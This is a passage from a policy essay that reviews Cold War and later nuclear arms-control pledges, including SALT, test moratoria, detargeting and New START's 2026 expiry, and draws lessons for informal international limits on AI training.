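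### Support for limits on AI and its priority among voters

Americans tend to favour international agreements when pollsters ask about them in general. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements*, published soon after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, reports on a survey about four agreements, including a hypothetical one to limit military uses of AI. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured US participation in three of the four. However, a limit on military uses is a different proposal from a cap on what private companies may train.

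Public support for wider limits on AI development is also plausible in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which cites sources from 2023 and 2025 but notes that data are sparse in most countries. American and British opinion is a poor guide to opinion in China, and it may have changed by late 2026.

Voters who support a treaty in a poll may not press their senators to vote for it. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey taken in December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START. Most Americans supported the treaty, but 52 percent had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing. Senators therefore had little reason to fear that voters would punish them for opposing it. Only 32 percent of the Republican senators who voted supported the treaty, which passed with six votes to spare out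 of 97 cast.

An AI treaty could likewise be popular and still fail. Voters might follow it more closely than a treaty on warheads, because many of them use AI or worry about its effect on their jobs. But support could shrink once opponents described the drawbacks, such as slower medical research or the risk of falling behind China if it cheated. In the climate experiments, among people without a pledge, the share who preferred a 25 percent cut to doing nothing fell from 68 to 52 percent as the monthly cost rose from $16 to $128. A poll on AI limits that omits the drawbacks therefore probably overstates the support a treaty would have after a long Senate debate.

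As of late 2026, the evidence gives little reason to think that most Americans oppose limits on AI. It is more plausible that too few care enough to vote out a senator who blocks a treaty, but polls that ask only about general support cannot show whether this is true. Pollsters would have to ask people how they rank AI against issues such as prices and health care, and whether a senator's vote on an AI treaty would change how they vote.

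## The SALT limits from 1972 to 1986

Between 1972 and 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear missiles, although the Senate never approved the limits as an Article II treaty. The binding SALT I Interim Agreement set the first limits. After it expired in 1977, each government said it would keep to them if the other did. They later made similar promises about SALT II, a treaty they signed in 1979 that the United States never ratified. President Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986.

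The Interim Agreement bound both countries in international law, and both houses of Congress approved it. Because it did not go through the treaty process, President Nixon avoided the requirement of a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but he still needed majorities in both houses. The agreement is a precedent for an AI deal that has majority support in Congress. For a president without that support, the precedent would be the nine years after 1977, when the limits depended only on promises.

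### What the two governments froze

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) started in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles and went to the Senate as an Article II treaty. The Interim Agreement limited the missiles themselves for five years while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement.

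The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) reproduces the text and the statements that the negotiators attached to it. The two governments promised not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. They could finish silos already under construction and modernise the missiles inside them. They could also add launchers on submarines up to a ceiling, but only as replacements for older launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the numbers on each side:

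| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launch tubes on submarines in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on launch tubes, with replacements | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The agreement itself contained no total for land-based launchers, so each government had to rely on its own count of the other's silos. It also did not cover bombers or the number of warheads, so both countries could still put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target.

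Negotiators limited launchers because satellites could detect them. The Soviet Union had rejected a 1964 US proposal for a freeze on missiles and bombers that would have required extensive inspections on Soviet territory. American planners turned to launchers around 1966. Sidney Graybeal, a former US official responsible for compliance, explained the change at a closed Senate hearing, saying that better intelligence had made the SALT agreements possible (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979).

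The agreement provided for no inspectors. Each country monitored the other with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and both promised not to interfere with these. They also promised not to deliberately conceal weapons in ways that would impede verification, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. The two governments could accept these rules despite their distrust because neither had to admit foreigners to its bases or believe the other's figures.

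The negotiators paired the missile freeze with the ABM Treaty because limits on defence made limits on offence easier to accept. A country that expects its rival to shoot down many of its missiles has a reason to build more. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger argued in a briefing for Congress, quoted by the National Security Archive, that limiting defences reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive missiles. The two agreements took effect together on October 3, 1972. Pairing them gave the temporary freeze some support from a ratified treaty of unlimited duration. The United States also warned that it might withdraw from the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years.

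### What Congress gained from being asked

Nixon sent the Interim Agreement to both houses because section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act required either a treaty or an act of Congress. The House approved it on August 18, 1972, by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* (1972). The agreement met more resistance in the Senate, where Henry Jackson, a Democrat who specialised in defence, objected that it let the Soviet Union keep far more launchers than the United States. The 1972 totals for silos and submarine tubes were 2,358 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States.

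The administration answered that the United States was ahead in multiple warheads, long-range bombers and overseas bases. Jackson was not persuaded. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, as quoted in a Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). He thought a technological lead might disappear while the unequal numbers remained. The White House first resisted this reasoning, but changed its position after the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had approved the agreement without reservations and Jackson had dropped a tougher proposal that threatened to end the agreement if the Soviet Union pursued a huge build-up.

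Under Jackson's final amendment, Congress would ask the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 and passed the resolution by 88 to 2 on September 14. The House then accepted the Senate's version, and Nixon signed it on September 30. The amendment was only a request and changed nothing in the agreement with Moscow, but American negotiators could see from it what the next treaty would need to win the Senate's consent. SALT II later set equal ceilings for the two countries.

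Jackson's amendment may not have been the cause, since any president who needed 67 senators would have had trouble defending unequal numbers a second time. But the vote had let Congress state its terms before negotiators settled the next deal. In *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*, Nixon (1972) also welcomed the debate because it informed the public, and the support of both parties because it showed that Congress had reached its own judgement. A president who announced an AI limit in a joint statement would get none of these benefits, and might not learn of senators' objections until they tried to undo the limit.

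Soviet negotiators argued that the extra submarines, which Jackson regarded as an unfair advantage, only partly made up for American submarine bases abroad and for the missile submarines of America's NATO allies. They also claimed a right to build more submarines if those allies did. The United States rejected the argument twice, the second time on the day of signature. The two governments had agreed on the numbers, so they could sign without agreeing on the reasons for them.

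Some senators worried instead that the limits would do too little. In the August 3 debate (Congressional Record, 1972), Edmund Muskie supported the ABM Treaty but complained that the Senate was considering it just after a bill that continued the build-up of offensive weapons. He said engineers had designed multiple warheads to overwhelm missile defences, so limiting those defences removed much of the reason for the warheads. But a limit on launchers did not stop either country from deploying multiple warheads.

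### Restraint before the vote

The two governments started observing the limits before Congress voted. On May 6, 1972, the Soviet delegation offered to observe both agreements from the day of signature, as the Americans wished. The American delegation accepted two weeks later, specifying that neither country would do anything the agreements prohibited unless one of them gave notice that it would not ratify or approve them. Congress could therefore still have ended this arrangement by rejecting the agreements.

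The standstill required some restraint. The United States was building missile defences at two sites to protect its missile silos, but the ABM Treaty allowed only one such site. The United States stopped work at the second, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, as soon as Nixon signed.

The Justice Department concluded in *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* that the standstill did not violate section 33, even though Congress had not yet voted. It also found that neither contract law nor the laws authorising and funding weapons prevented the president from telling agencies to respect the limits in the meantime.

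A president could use a similar standstill for AI while Congress considered a binding deal. But Nixon could stop the work at Malmstrom because it was a government project, whereas private AI developers would have to agree to join.

### Disputes and the Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss possible violations, and the Interim Agreement used the same body. Its members, a commissioner and deputy from each country with their advisers, started meeting in Geneva in spring 1973 and met at least twice a year. They considered questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so that one government could ask about a suspicious silo without first accusing the other of cheating. They had no power to rule on who was right.

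American intelligence agencies watched Soviet activity, and a group of officials from several agencies studied anything doubtful. The president then decided whether to raise it. The United States brought its first complaints to a special session in early 1975. The State Department's account of the disputes, reprinted with the 1979 hearing, includes these:

| Raised by | Concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
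| United States | New Soviet silos that might hold extra missiles | Soviet officials said they were launch-control centres. The United States came to agree and closed the matter in 1977. |
| United States | More concealment of Soviet weapons programmes in 1974 | By early 1975, concealment no longer seemed to be increasing. |
| United States | An air-defence radar that seemed to track missiles in tests | The Soviet Union denied a breach. The activity stopped soon afterwards. |
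| United States | Failure to dismantle 41 old launchers on time | The Soviet Union admitted the delay and met a new deadline of June 1, 1976. |
| United States | A large net over a test silo in 1977 | The Soviet Union said the agreement did not apply, then removed the net. |
| Soviet Union | Shelters over American missile silos | The United States cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. |
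| Soviet Union | 177 disused American launchers | The United States gave evidence that it could not quickly reactivate them. |

The case of the 41 launchers is the best evidence that the limits affected what the Soviet Union did. It had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines, and it fell behind. Soviet officials acknowledged this before the Americans raised it. They also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until the work was complete. The State Department reported that they finished the dismantling and held back the submarines as promised, although it later noticed minor departures from the dismantling procedures.

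The United States also changed its behaviour. American crews used shelters of about 2,700 square feet to protect silos from the weather during construction, and the Soviet Union complained that the shelters blocked its satellites' view. American officials insisted the shelters were legal, but made them smaller and finally gave them up. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate Soviet complaint.

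The State Department wrote this account in July 1979, when the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had an interest in presenting the disputes as settled. But the account does include failures. For example, the Soviets reported that they had dismantled several test launchers under the agreed procedures, when American intelligence showed that they had not fully done so. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* was more critical and warned that incremental violations could alter the military balance.

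The commission met in private, and neither side could publish its proceedings without the other's consent. Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, believed that this privacy allowed franker discussion. The secrecy also left the public unable to judge the results. Press leaks before the 1975 session led the Soviet Union to complain. The administration informed several congressional committees of any understandings the commission reached. A similar body for AI could let governments discuss a suspicious data centre without revealing how they had found it, but senators who heard nothing might assume that the other country was cheating.

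### The missile that Congress thought it had stopped

The most serious dispute was over what counted as a "heavy" missile. The Interim Agreement forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy", and the Soviet delegation refused to accept a definition. On the last day of negotiations, the Americans therefore declared that they would treat any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light missile as heavy. Soviet negotiators made clear that they did not agree.

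The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a much larger missile than the light ones it replaced. The United States raised the matter in 1975, although the State Department accepted that the missile did not violate the agreement. Members of Congress felt misled, and when Graybeal went to explain the SS-19, they asked whether it violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". He acknowledged that some of the administration's 1972 explanations had suggested the American declaration would help control the size of Soviet missiles.

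Graybeal concluded that unilateral statements were not a reliable way to influence the Soviet Union, which considered only the agreed text binding. He described the "spirit of the agreement" as an American invention. The same problem could arise if the White House announced in a readout that China had agreed to limit "dangerous" AI models, but Chinese officials had never accepted an American definition of the word. Congress might then support the deal because of a promise China did not think it had made.

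The two countries eventually solved the problem in SALT II by defining heavy missiles by their weight at launch and the weight they could carry. But Graybeal did not think more precision was always better, because exact limits on testing could show a government how to design a weapon that just avoided them. He preferred a broad ban on deliberate concealment, under which American officials could challenge practices nobody had foreseen. For AI, this would favour an exact numerical cap on training but a general rule against hiding training runs.

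### The parallel pledges of 1977

By summer 1977, the Interim Agreement had only a few months left and SALT II was not ready. President Carter's advisers discussed the problem in July, as the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* shows. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance preferred not to ask Congress or the Soviet Union for an extension yet. He did not want Congress to debate the Interim Agreement and SALT in general then. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, wondered whether to approach Moscow sooner, since Soviet leaders might otherwise use the deadline to apply pressure in September. His deputy, David Aaron, feared that the Soviets would refuse. The group decided to do nothing for the moment.

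In late September 1977, the two governments avoided a formal extension of the Interim Agreement by making separate declarations, so there was no joint text to approve. Each said it intended to take no action inconsistent with the expiring agreement while the talks continued, provided that the other showed the same restraint. The CIA's *Soviet-U.S. Bilateral Agreements* therefore lists the agreement as having expired that October, and notes that both parties had said they would continue to abide by it until SALT II replaced it.

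The Carter administration argued that section 33 did not apply because its declaration was a statement of policy and created no obligation. This position was bolder than Nixon's in 1972, because Nixon's standstill covered only the months before Congress voted on the agreements, while Carter was continuing limits that Congress had approved for just five years. The legal question had been open enough that the Congressional Research Service's *Implications of Extending the SALT I Interim Agreement* (1977) examined whether an extension was lawful and whether Congress would need to approve it.

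Congress let the arrangement stand. Senators probably had less reason to contest it because they expected to vote on its replacement soon. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that on September 22, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko conditionally offered Vance a limit of 820 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, when the Americans wanted 800. This exchange suggests that both governments thought a treaty was close. They intended their promise to last for months, but it covered nearly two years.

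The ABM Treaty, which remained in force, also gave the pledges legal support. It protected the satellites that checked compliance with it, and the same satellites could count missile silos. It also preserved the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could take complaints. For example, the Soviet Union had complained under the Interim Agreement about US silo shelters. The United States stopped using them in May 1979, 19 months after that agreement expired, though partly to settle a related question in the SALT II talks. An informal US–China limit on AI would have no related ratified treaty to protect monitoring and provide a place to take complaints.

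### SALT II without ratification

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It would have limited each country to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, including at most 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. After Carter gave up on ratification, each government said it would respect the treaty if the other did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan had attacked the treaty in his 1980 campaign, but in May 1982 he too promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

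The informal version of SALT II was weaker than the treaty, because the Soviet Union never made the reductions that ratification would have required. Vance told senators in November 1977 that the agreement then taking shape would force the Soviet Union to dismantle about 300 missiles and bombers, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). When Brezhnev signed the final treaty, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 missiles and bombers, and the treaty would have required it to cut that total to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Under the promises not to undercut the unratified treaty, the United States could expect the Soviet Union only to stay at or below the number it already had.

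Both governments retired some weapons to stay within the limits. The Soviet Union removed missile tubes from older submarines as new ones entered service. In 1985 Reagan chose to dismantle the missile submarine USS Sam Rayburn so that a new Trident submarine would not put the country over the limit on missiles with multiple warheads. This was a real concession, even though the older submarine was near the end of its service life.

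By then the two sides were arguing more openly. In reports to Congress in 1984 and 1985, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating its political commitment to SALT II. One complaint was that the Soviets encoded the data their missiles sent back during tests, which made it harder for American intelligence to check the missiles' features. Another was that the SS-25 was a second new type of land-based missile, when the treaty allowed only one. Soviet officials replied that the SS-25 was a modernised version of an old missile and that the treaty permitted encoding unless it impeded verification. Disputes about technical features like these were harder to settle with satellite photographs than a count of silos.

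In May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its strategic forces on the SALT limits. The House voted that August to deny money for weapons that would break the main limits, but it dropped the ban in October as Reagan prepared to meet Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. In November the United States exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 by equipping another B-52 bomber with cruise missiles.

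Reagan could end the policy with an announcement, whereas a government withdrawing from the Interim Agreement had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, so ratification alone would not have kept the limits in force in 1986. But ratification would have required the Soviet reductions and made an earlier exit harder.

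### Why the limits lasted

The simplest explanation is that both governments could count launchers. A new silo took a long time to build, and satellites photographed it many times before it was ready. In the repeated game described earlier, this meant that detection was fast compared with the time a cheater needed to gain anything important. Graybeal added that a Soviet government planning to cheat would have had to accept delays, extra expense and less reliable missiles, because it could not test a hidden weapon properly. The record supports this explanation, since the clearest successes concerned silos, nets and old launchers, while the lasting disputes were about missile size and test data.

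Visibility let each side detect cheating, and each wanted the limits because it had reason to fear what the other would do without them. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union was still adding launchers and the United States was not, so a freeze capped a Soviet force that might otherwise have kept growing. Soviet leaders faced American advantages in bombers, warheads and submarine bases. Vance told senators in 1977 that SALT II would leave the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States expected it to have without an agreement. Such forecasts are uncertain, and an administration promoting a treaty may choose a high one.

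The limits also required little change to what the two countries already planned. Vance said in the same briefing that American programmes could "go forward as planned" under SALT II. In 1972 the Pentagon had responded to the freeze by recommending that the United States pursue technological superiority instead of larger numbers. Over the following years both countries added thousands of warheads without exceeding the limits on launchers. Reagan abandoned the ceiling on bombers and multiple-warhead missiles when it interfered with a programme he wanted.

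The limits did lead governments to change some plans, as the halted site at Malmstrom, the delayed Soviet submarines and the dismantled Sam Rayburn show. But these changes were small compared with the size of the arsenals, and neither country had to give up a weapon it considered essential. The Soviet response to Reagan's decision also suggests that the limits held back little. In December 1986 the Soviet Union said it would keep observing them for the time being, although the United States had just exceeded one. If only the American promise had been holding back a large Soviet build-up, the Soviet Union would have been more likely to start it then.

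An informal cap on training compute would be most likely to last if it resembled the launcher freeze. Satellites can find very large data centres, and a cap slightly above what developers already planned to use would barely restrict them. But developers could then work on better algorithms, as missile designers worked on multiple warheads, and the models could become much more dangerous while both countries stayed under the cap. This could also happen faster than it did with missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to watch new missiles being tested and deployed, whereas a developer can train a new model in months inside a building that looks the same from above.

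## Nuclear pledges made without verification

The SALT limits lasted partly because satellites could count missile silos. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, like the one in the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, would be much harder to check, because it concerns software and procedures inside another country's command system. The closest precedents are nuclear pledges made without agreed inspections.

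### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On March 31, 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain went ahead with test series they were about to start. In August, experts from both blocs concluded that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could detect most explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva, and Britain made a similar offer.

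All three countries hurried to test before the suspension began. The United States set off 37 explosions in Nevada in seven weeks. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, after the talks opened. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it anyway, and none of the three tested again for almost three years.

The promises became looser. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960, and Soviet leaders later used the French tests to justify their own. The governments had never settled whether a French test would end the arrangement.

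In July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. The Soviet Union announced the decision on August 30 and tested two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States conducted an underground test on September 15 but was not ready for a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. From January 1960, however, scientists at Los Alamos had secretly run about 35 small nuclear experiments. Each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, and American officials did not count them as tests.

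The moratorium on nuclear tests did not forbid preparing for them, and the Soviet Union gained its advantage from months of preparation before it resumed testing in September 1961. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that he had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium", but inspectors watching for explosions would have found nothing until the tests resumed. An informal pause in training large AI models would have the same weakness, because a country could respect it while stockpiling chips and designing its next model, then pull ahead as soon as the pause ended.

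The moratorium helped produce a treaty. At the Geneva talks, both sides did years of technical work on detection. In June 1963 Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Two months later the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all except underground tests and left each country to monitor the others by its own means. The Senate approved it 80 to 19.

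A later moratorium has lasted much longer. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and has not resumed it, even though the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The country has given up little by not testing. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the heads of the weapons laboratories judge every year that they have no current need to test.

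Suspected nuclear tests are harder to investigate without a test ban treaty in force. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said China had carried out a small nuclear test near its Lop Nur site on June 22, 2020, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. China denied it. The test ban organisation's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but the organisation's head said the data alone could not establish their cause. The treaty provides for on-site inspections of suspected tests, but only once it enters into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

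### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 made American officials worry about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across the Soviet republics. George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for proposals in early September and announced the result on television on September 27. Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later. Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved that December, confirmed Gorbachev's pledges and added to them. The main promises were:

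| Leader | Short-range weapons | Long-range weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, September 27, 1991 | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range land-based missiles. Remove short-range weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. | Take bombers and 450 older missiles off alert. Cancel plans for mobile missiles. |
| Gorbachev, October 5, 1991 | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range land-based missiles. Remove short-range weapons from ships and submarines. Put air-defence warheads in storage and destroy some of them. | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert. Stop nuclear tests for a year. |
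| Bush, January 28, 1992 | No new pledge | Stop building B-2 bombers after 20. Cancel a new small missile. |
| Yeltsin, January 29, 1992 | Destroy a third of the sea-based weapons, half of the air-defence warheads and half of the weapons for aircraft. | Stop building two types of heavy bomber. |

The American withdrawals covered about 1,300 artillery shells, 850 warheads for Lance missiles and 500 weapons that the Navy normally deployed. NATO also decided in late 1991 to remove about 700 American bombs from Europe. The last nuclear weapons left South Korea by the end of that year, and the Navy finished its withdrawal by July 1992. Russia moved all the short-range weapons in the other former Soviet republics to its own territory by May 1992. Dismantling took longer on both sides, and the United States took apart its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003.

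By contrast, negotiators had spent nine years on the START I treaty, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991. It entered into force in December 1994 and gave each side seven more years to make its cuts. START II, which grew partly out of proposals in the January 1992 speeches, never took effect, although both legislatures eventually approved it. A treaty on short-range weapons would probably have taken even longer. The warheads are small, and the aircraft and guns that deliver them can often use ordinary ammunition too, so inspectors would have had to enter storage sites and count the warheads.

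Jeremy Faust's chapter on the episode in Potter and Bidgood's *End of an Era* (2021) is titled "Cooperating Unilaterally". Each president announced cuts he could order himself and challenged the other to match them. Neither waited for proof that the other had acted before starting the first withdrawals. Bush could do this because most of the weapons had lost their purpose. Many of the land-based ones could reach only targets in Germany and its neighbours, but Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. Nuclear weapons on ships took up space and training time, and complicated port visits in countries that did not want them.

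Soviet and Russian leaders had even stronger reasons to make cuts. They risked losing control of weapons in republics that were becoming independent, and they had little money to guard or maintain them. Soviet warheads also had fairly short service lives, so many would soon have needed replacing. The initiatives are therefore good evidence that two governments can quickly carry out cuts that both want, but much weaker evidence that an unverified promise can make a government give up something it values.

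### Doubts about Russia's side of the bargain

Nobody outside Russia knows how completely it kept its promises. The Soviet Union never published how many short-range warheads it had, and estimates for 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. In 2000 Russia's foreign minister said the destruction of artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads was almost complete. Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said in 2004 that there was considerable concern that Russia had not fully met its commitments. Russia replied that its pledges had been acts of goodwill, not obligations, and that it had carried out practically all of them.

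The State Department's 2020 compliance report still gave the initiatives their own chapter, but the 2025 edition did not. The department describes states as "complying" with binding agreements but "adhering" to political commitments like the initiatives, and it calls only a breach of a binding agreement a "violation".

The uncertainty persists. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an American admiral's estimate that Russia has up to 2,000 short-range warheads, and an independent estimate of 1,477. Even the higher figure would mean a cut of more than 80 percent from the lowest estimate for 1991. Russia clearly got rid of most of these weapons, but nobody can tell from these totals whether it destroyed every shell it said it would.

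Both countries have also moved away from the initiatives, which required no formal withdrawal. Vladimir Putin said in 2023 that Russia had placed short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, which would undo part of what Bush announced. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate verifiable limits on short-range weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Russia had little reason to agree because the United States had already given up most of what it could have traded.

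### The detargeting pledges of 1994 and 1998

On January 14, 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by May 30 their countries would stop aiming long-range nuclear missiles at each other in day-to-day operations. The change was mostly in software. The United States removed target coordinates from the computers of its newer missiles. Minuteman III missiles needed a target for their guidance systems to work, so crews set them to points in the open ocean. Russia gave its missiles a "zero" flight plan with no target.

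Both countries kept their war plans, and crews could send the old target coordinates back to a missile electronically within seconds or minutes. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and leading expert on nuclear command, estimated that Russia's general staff could do this in about ten seconds. He also argued that a Russian missile launched by accident would revert to its wartime target, so the pledge might not have protected American cities even from an accident.

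The other side could not check any of this. Satellite photographs of a silo do not show the data in the missile's computer. An inspector who could read the computer would learn only its current setting. No military would have let a rival near the systems that hold its targets and launch codes anyway.

Clinton and Jiang Zemin made a similar detargeting pledge in Beijing on June 27, 1998. China had wanted the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, as Russia had promised China in 1994. The United States refused, but detargeting was acceptable to both. The pledge changed even less than the U.S. agreement with Russia. China then had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and American analysts believed it kept them without fuel or warheads. Its crews would have needed hours to prepare a launch, so re-entering a target would hardly have delayed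 them.

### Whether such pledges are empty

Detargeting would not have prevented a deliberate attack, and it may have made the public feel safer than it was. Clinton repeatedly told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children, without adding that the missiles could be retargeted in ten seconds. Because the pledge was so easy to reverse, it was also little evidence of either side's intentions.

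Defenders of the 1994 detargeting pledge can argue that it makes accidents less dangerous. An American missile aimed at the ocean would fall into the sea if someone launched it by mistake, which could prevent a war. The United States benefits from this precaution even if Russia cheats, which may be why it lasted. Crews also train to follow such an order, and a later official needs a reason to change it. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy reaffirmed ocean targeting as standing practice.

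A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches could affect planners more than detargeting did. Detargeting could be reversed in ten seconds, but an automated launch system takes years to design, fund and test, and a public promise gives officials who oppose the project an argument at every stage. However, the other side could not inspect the software, just as it could not check a missile's target, and a government might secretly build the system while keeping humans in charge for now. The Soviet preparations of 1961 suggest that secret development is the more serious risk.

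The evidence that pledges lead to further talks is mixed. The 1958 moratorium came before a treaty, though the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably did more to persuade Kennedy and Khrushchev to sign one. Removing American weapons from South Korea helped North and South Korea agree on a denuclearisation declaration within months, but North Korea later built nuclear weapons. The 1998 pledge did not lead to lasting nuclear talks between the United States and China. China suspended military contacts the following year, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade.

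In a declaration issued in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set out no steps towards limits. Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed the same sentence in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the new declaration useful but "woefully insufficient", noting that the five powers had held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

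Xi's opening remarks were slightly more encouraging. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out that he did not repeat China's usual refusal to discuss arms control until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts. That omission is weak evidence of a new policy, though, and the promised talks will be a better test.

### New START after February 2026

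New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, but the United States never made a matching promise. In 1977, by contrast, Washington and Moscow each publicly declared that they would keep to the expiring SALT limits.

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It permitted only one extension, which Biden and Putin used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep the main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Russia's foreign ministry reported on February 4, 2026, that it had received no formal reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

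A deal seemed close for a few hours. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had negotiated with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi, on the sidelines of talks about Ukraine. One source said both sides would observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while they discussed a new one. An American official said the agreement would have to be "a handshake" because the law did not allow another extension. The State Department's arms control officials took no active part, and both presidents still had to approve the plan.

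The two governments then described the talks differently:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Trump | The United States should negotiate a better treaty "rather than extend" this one. |
| February 6 | Dmitry Peskov, Kremlin spokesman | Both sides understood that they would act responsibly and start talks soon, but an informal extension was hard to imagine. |
| February 11 | Sergey Lavrov, Russian foreign minister | Russia would keep the limits only while the United States did not exceed them. |
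| February 17 | Christopher Yeaw, State Department | He knew of no informal agreement, and the limits no longer bound the United States. |

Lavrov told the Duma he had reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to abandon the limits (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). If Trump's envoys had given him that impression, Russia was relying on an assurance that the State Department's arms control officials said they knew nothing about.

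By summer, Russian officials no longer suggested that there was any understanding. In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said the United States had not announced an increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to load more from its reserves and convert some aircraft to carry them, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Gatilov* (2026). In August, Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026) cited a source who said that the two countries were holding no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in further proposals. In November, Russia's allies formally expressed regret that its offer had not been taken up, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

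The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them before the treaty expired. In early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data on its forces, notices of their movements and measurements from missile tests. The United States responded by withholding the same information and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. The two countries still had agreements from 1988 and 1989, independent of New START, to notify each other of missile launches and major bomber exercises.

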